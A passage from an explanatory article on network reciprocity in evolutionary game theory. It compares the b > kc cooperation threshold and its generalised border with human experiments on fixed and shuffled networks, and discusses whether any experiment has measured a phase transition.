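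Whether cooperators are rare or common, selection tends to increase cooperation if b exceeds kc and reduce it if b is below kc. The donation game therefore has a single threshold at b = kc, with no stable mixture of cooperators and defectors and no minimum number of cooperators needed before selection favours them. But selection "favours" cooperation only in the sense that a lone cooperator among N − 1 defectors takes over with a probability above 1/N, its chance under random replacement, and most lone cooperators still disappear. The change at b = kc is not a first-order transition, because it is only a change in the sign of a small bias.

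The rule depends on the order of events. In birth-death updating, an individual first reproduces with a probability that depends on its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, showed that weak selection never favours cooperation under this updating, whatever the starting arrangement. Noisy imitators on the square lattice needed a benefit of more than 47 times the cost at K = 0.1. But the critical cost of 1/4 that Lee and colleagues found at high noise without the wealth factor matches the rule for k = 4.

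For games other than the donation game, there is a generalised condition, which on the usual scale becomes

$$T-S<\frac{k+1}{k-1}.$$

With four neighbours, the border is T − S = 5/3, which crosses the prisoner's dilemma region. As the number of neighbours, k, grows, the border approaches the line for myopic players, T − S = 1.

### When fixed neighbours helped

In 2014, Rand, Nowak and colleagues pointed out in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most earlier experiments had used payoffs on the defection side of this border. They then ran two experiments in which they placed players on a ring and linked each one to the nearest one, two or three people on each side.

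The first experiment placed 109 participants at Yale in sessions of about eight, with k = 2 and b = 6c. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when a computer shuffled them. The difference in cooperation in the second half was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (P = 0.039).

The second experiment had 1,163 participants, recruited online, and covered every combination of k = 2, 4 or 6 with b/c = 2, 4 or 6. Each combination had four sessions, in which about 24 people played 15 rounds. When b exceeded kc, cooperation stabilised in the second half of the rounds and cooperators formed clusters; otherwise, cooperation kept falling. Shuffling the players made cooperation fall even when b exceeded kc.

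| Experiment | k | T − S | Border | Did fixed neighbours help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 2.00 | 1.67 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 8 | 1.43 | 1.29 | Hardly |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 4 | 1.43 | 1.67 | Hardly |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | 2 | 1.40 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online, b = 6c | 4 | 1.40 | 1.67 | Yes, in pooled data |

Under the rule, cooperation should be favoured wherever T − S is below the border. The Aragón experiment is an exception, despite its favourable payoffs and 625 players on a real square lattice. Rand and colleagues object that it was a single run, and that school students may experiment more than adults. Such exploration raises the benefit that cooperation needs. In the online games with b above kc, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1 per cent of the time. At that rate, the required ratio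 b/c rises from 2 to 3.35 for two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 for four. The Aragón payoffs are equivalent to a ratio of 5.67, so somewhat more exploration could raise the required ratio above that. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to test unless experimenters also measure exploration and calculate the threshold from it.

The online results do not locate the switch precisely. No combination had b between kc and 1.5kc, so a threshold anywhere in that range would fit. Two of the three favourable combinations also had only two neighbours, which makes it easier to reward or punish a particular person. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation still fell in earlier experiments with fixed partners, and that the effect remains when they control for b/c.

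People may not be copying as the theory assumes, even if the threshold is right. When b is larger than kc, a cooperator with a single cooperating neighbour covers her costs. Rand and colleagues note that people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it could therefore produce the same threshold. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* offers another explanation, that players learn from the results of their own choices. Its simulations with two neighbours gave more cooperation on a fixed network than on a shuffled one at b = 6c, but not at b = 2c.

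### No measured phase boundary

No experiment appears to have traced a phase boundary or tested for a first-order transition. The German and Spanish experiments each used one set of payoffs. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a later experiment in which people could move around a grid, used payoffs of 8, 6, 2 and 0. On the usual scale these give T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the same point Traulsen and colleagues had tested. The nine combinations tested online cover three points on the plane, all in the donation game. A ring with a few neighbours is also closer to a line than to a square lattice.

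*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) comes closest to placing people on a phase diagram. It fits the Aragón data with a model in which players weigh their own gain against conforming to a norm, and concludes that such groups can be near a critical point. But the critical point is a property of the fitted model, and nobody varied the payoffs to test whether the players' behaviour changed there. A model with a mixture of fixed player types also reproduced similar data from Madrid without a critical point.

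People also seem to change their update rule with the payoffs, so a phase diagram drawn from a rule measured at one set of payoffs may be wrong at others. In the online experiment, cooperators among cooperators defected 14.1 per cent of the time when b was at or below kc, nearly three times as often as when b was above kc.

The stag hunt would be the natural place to look for a jump, since myopic players and imitators both have a first-order transition there. The exact theory for myopic players shows how little exploration such a jump can withstand. At the critical noise on the line S = T − 1, a player whose four neighbours all make the same choice as she does switches with probability

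$$\frac{1}{1+(1+\sqrt2)^4}\approx 0.029.$$

With more exploration than this, the jump disappears. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 16 to 17 per cent of the time in the online experiment and 25 per cent in the German one. If people explored this often in a stag hunt and otherwise behaved like myopic players, even a very large lattice would change smoothly. They might explore less, though. Grujić and colleagues interpret many of these switches as deliberate attempts to restart cooperation, which players who already cooperate with their neighbours don't need to do.

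The four main experiments also ran for at most 60 rounds in any one condition, far too few to expect a critical block to form by chance. Rand and colleagues suggest using artificial players to help start clusters of cooperators. In a stag hunt, such players could set up the half-and-half start that researchers use in simulations to locate the transition, and people could then take over.
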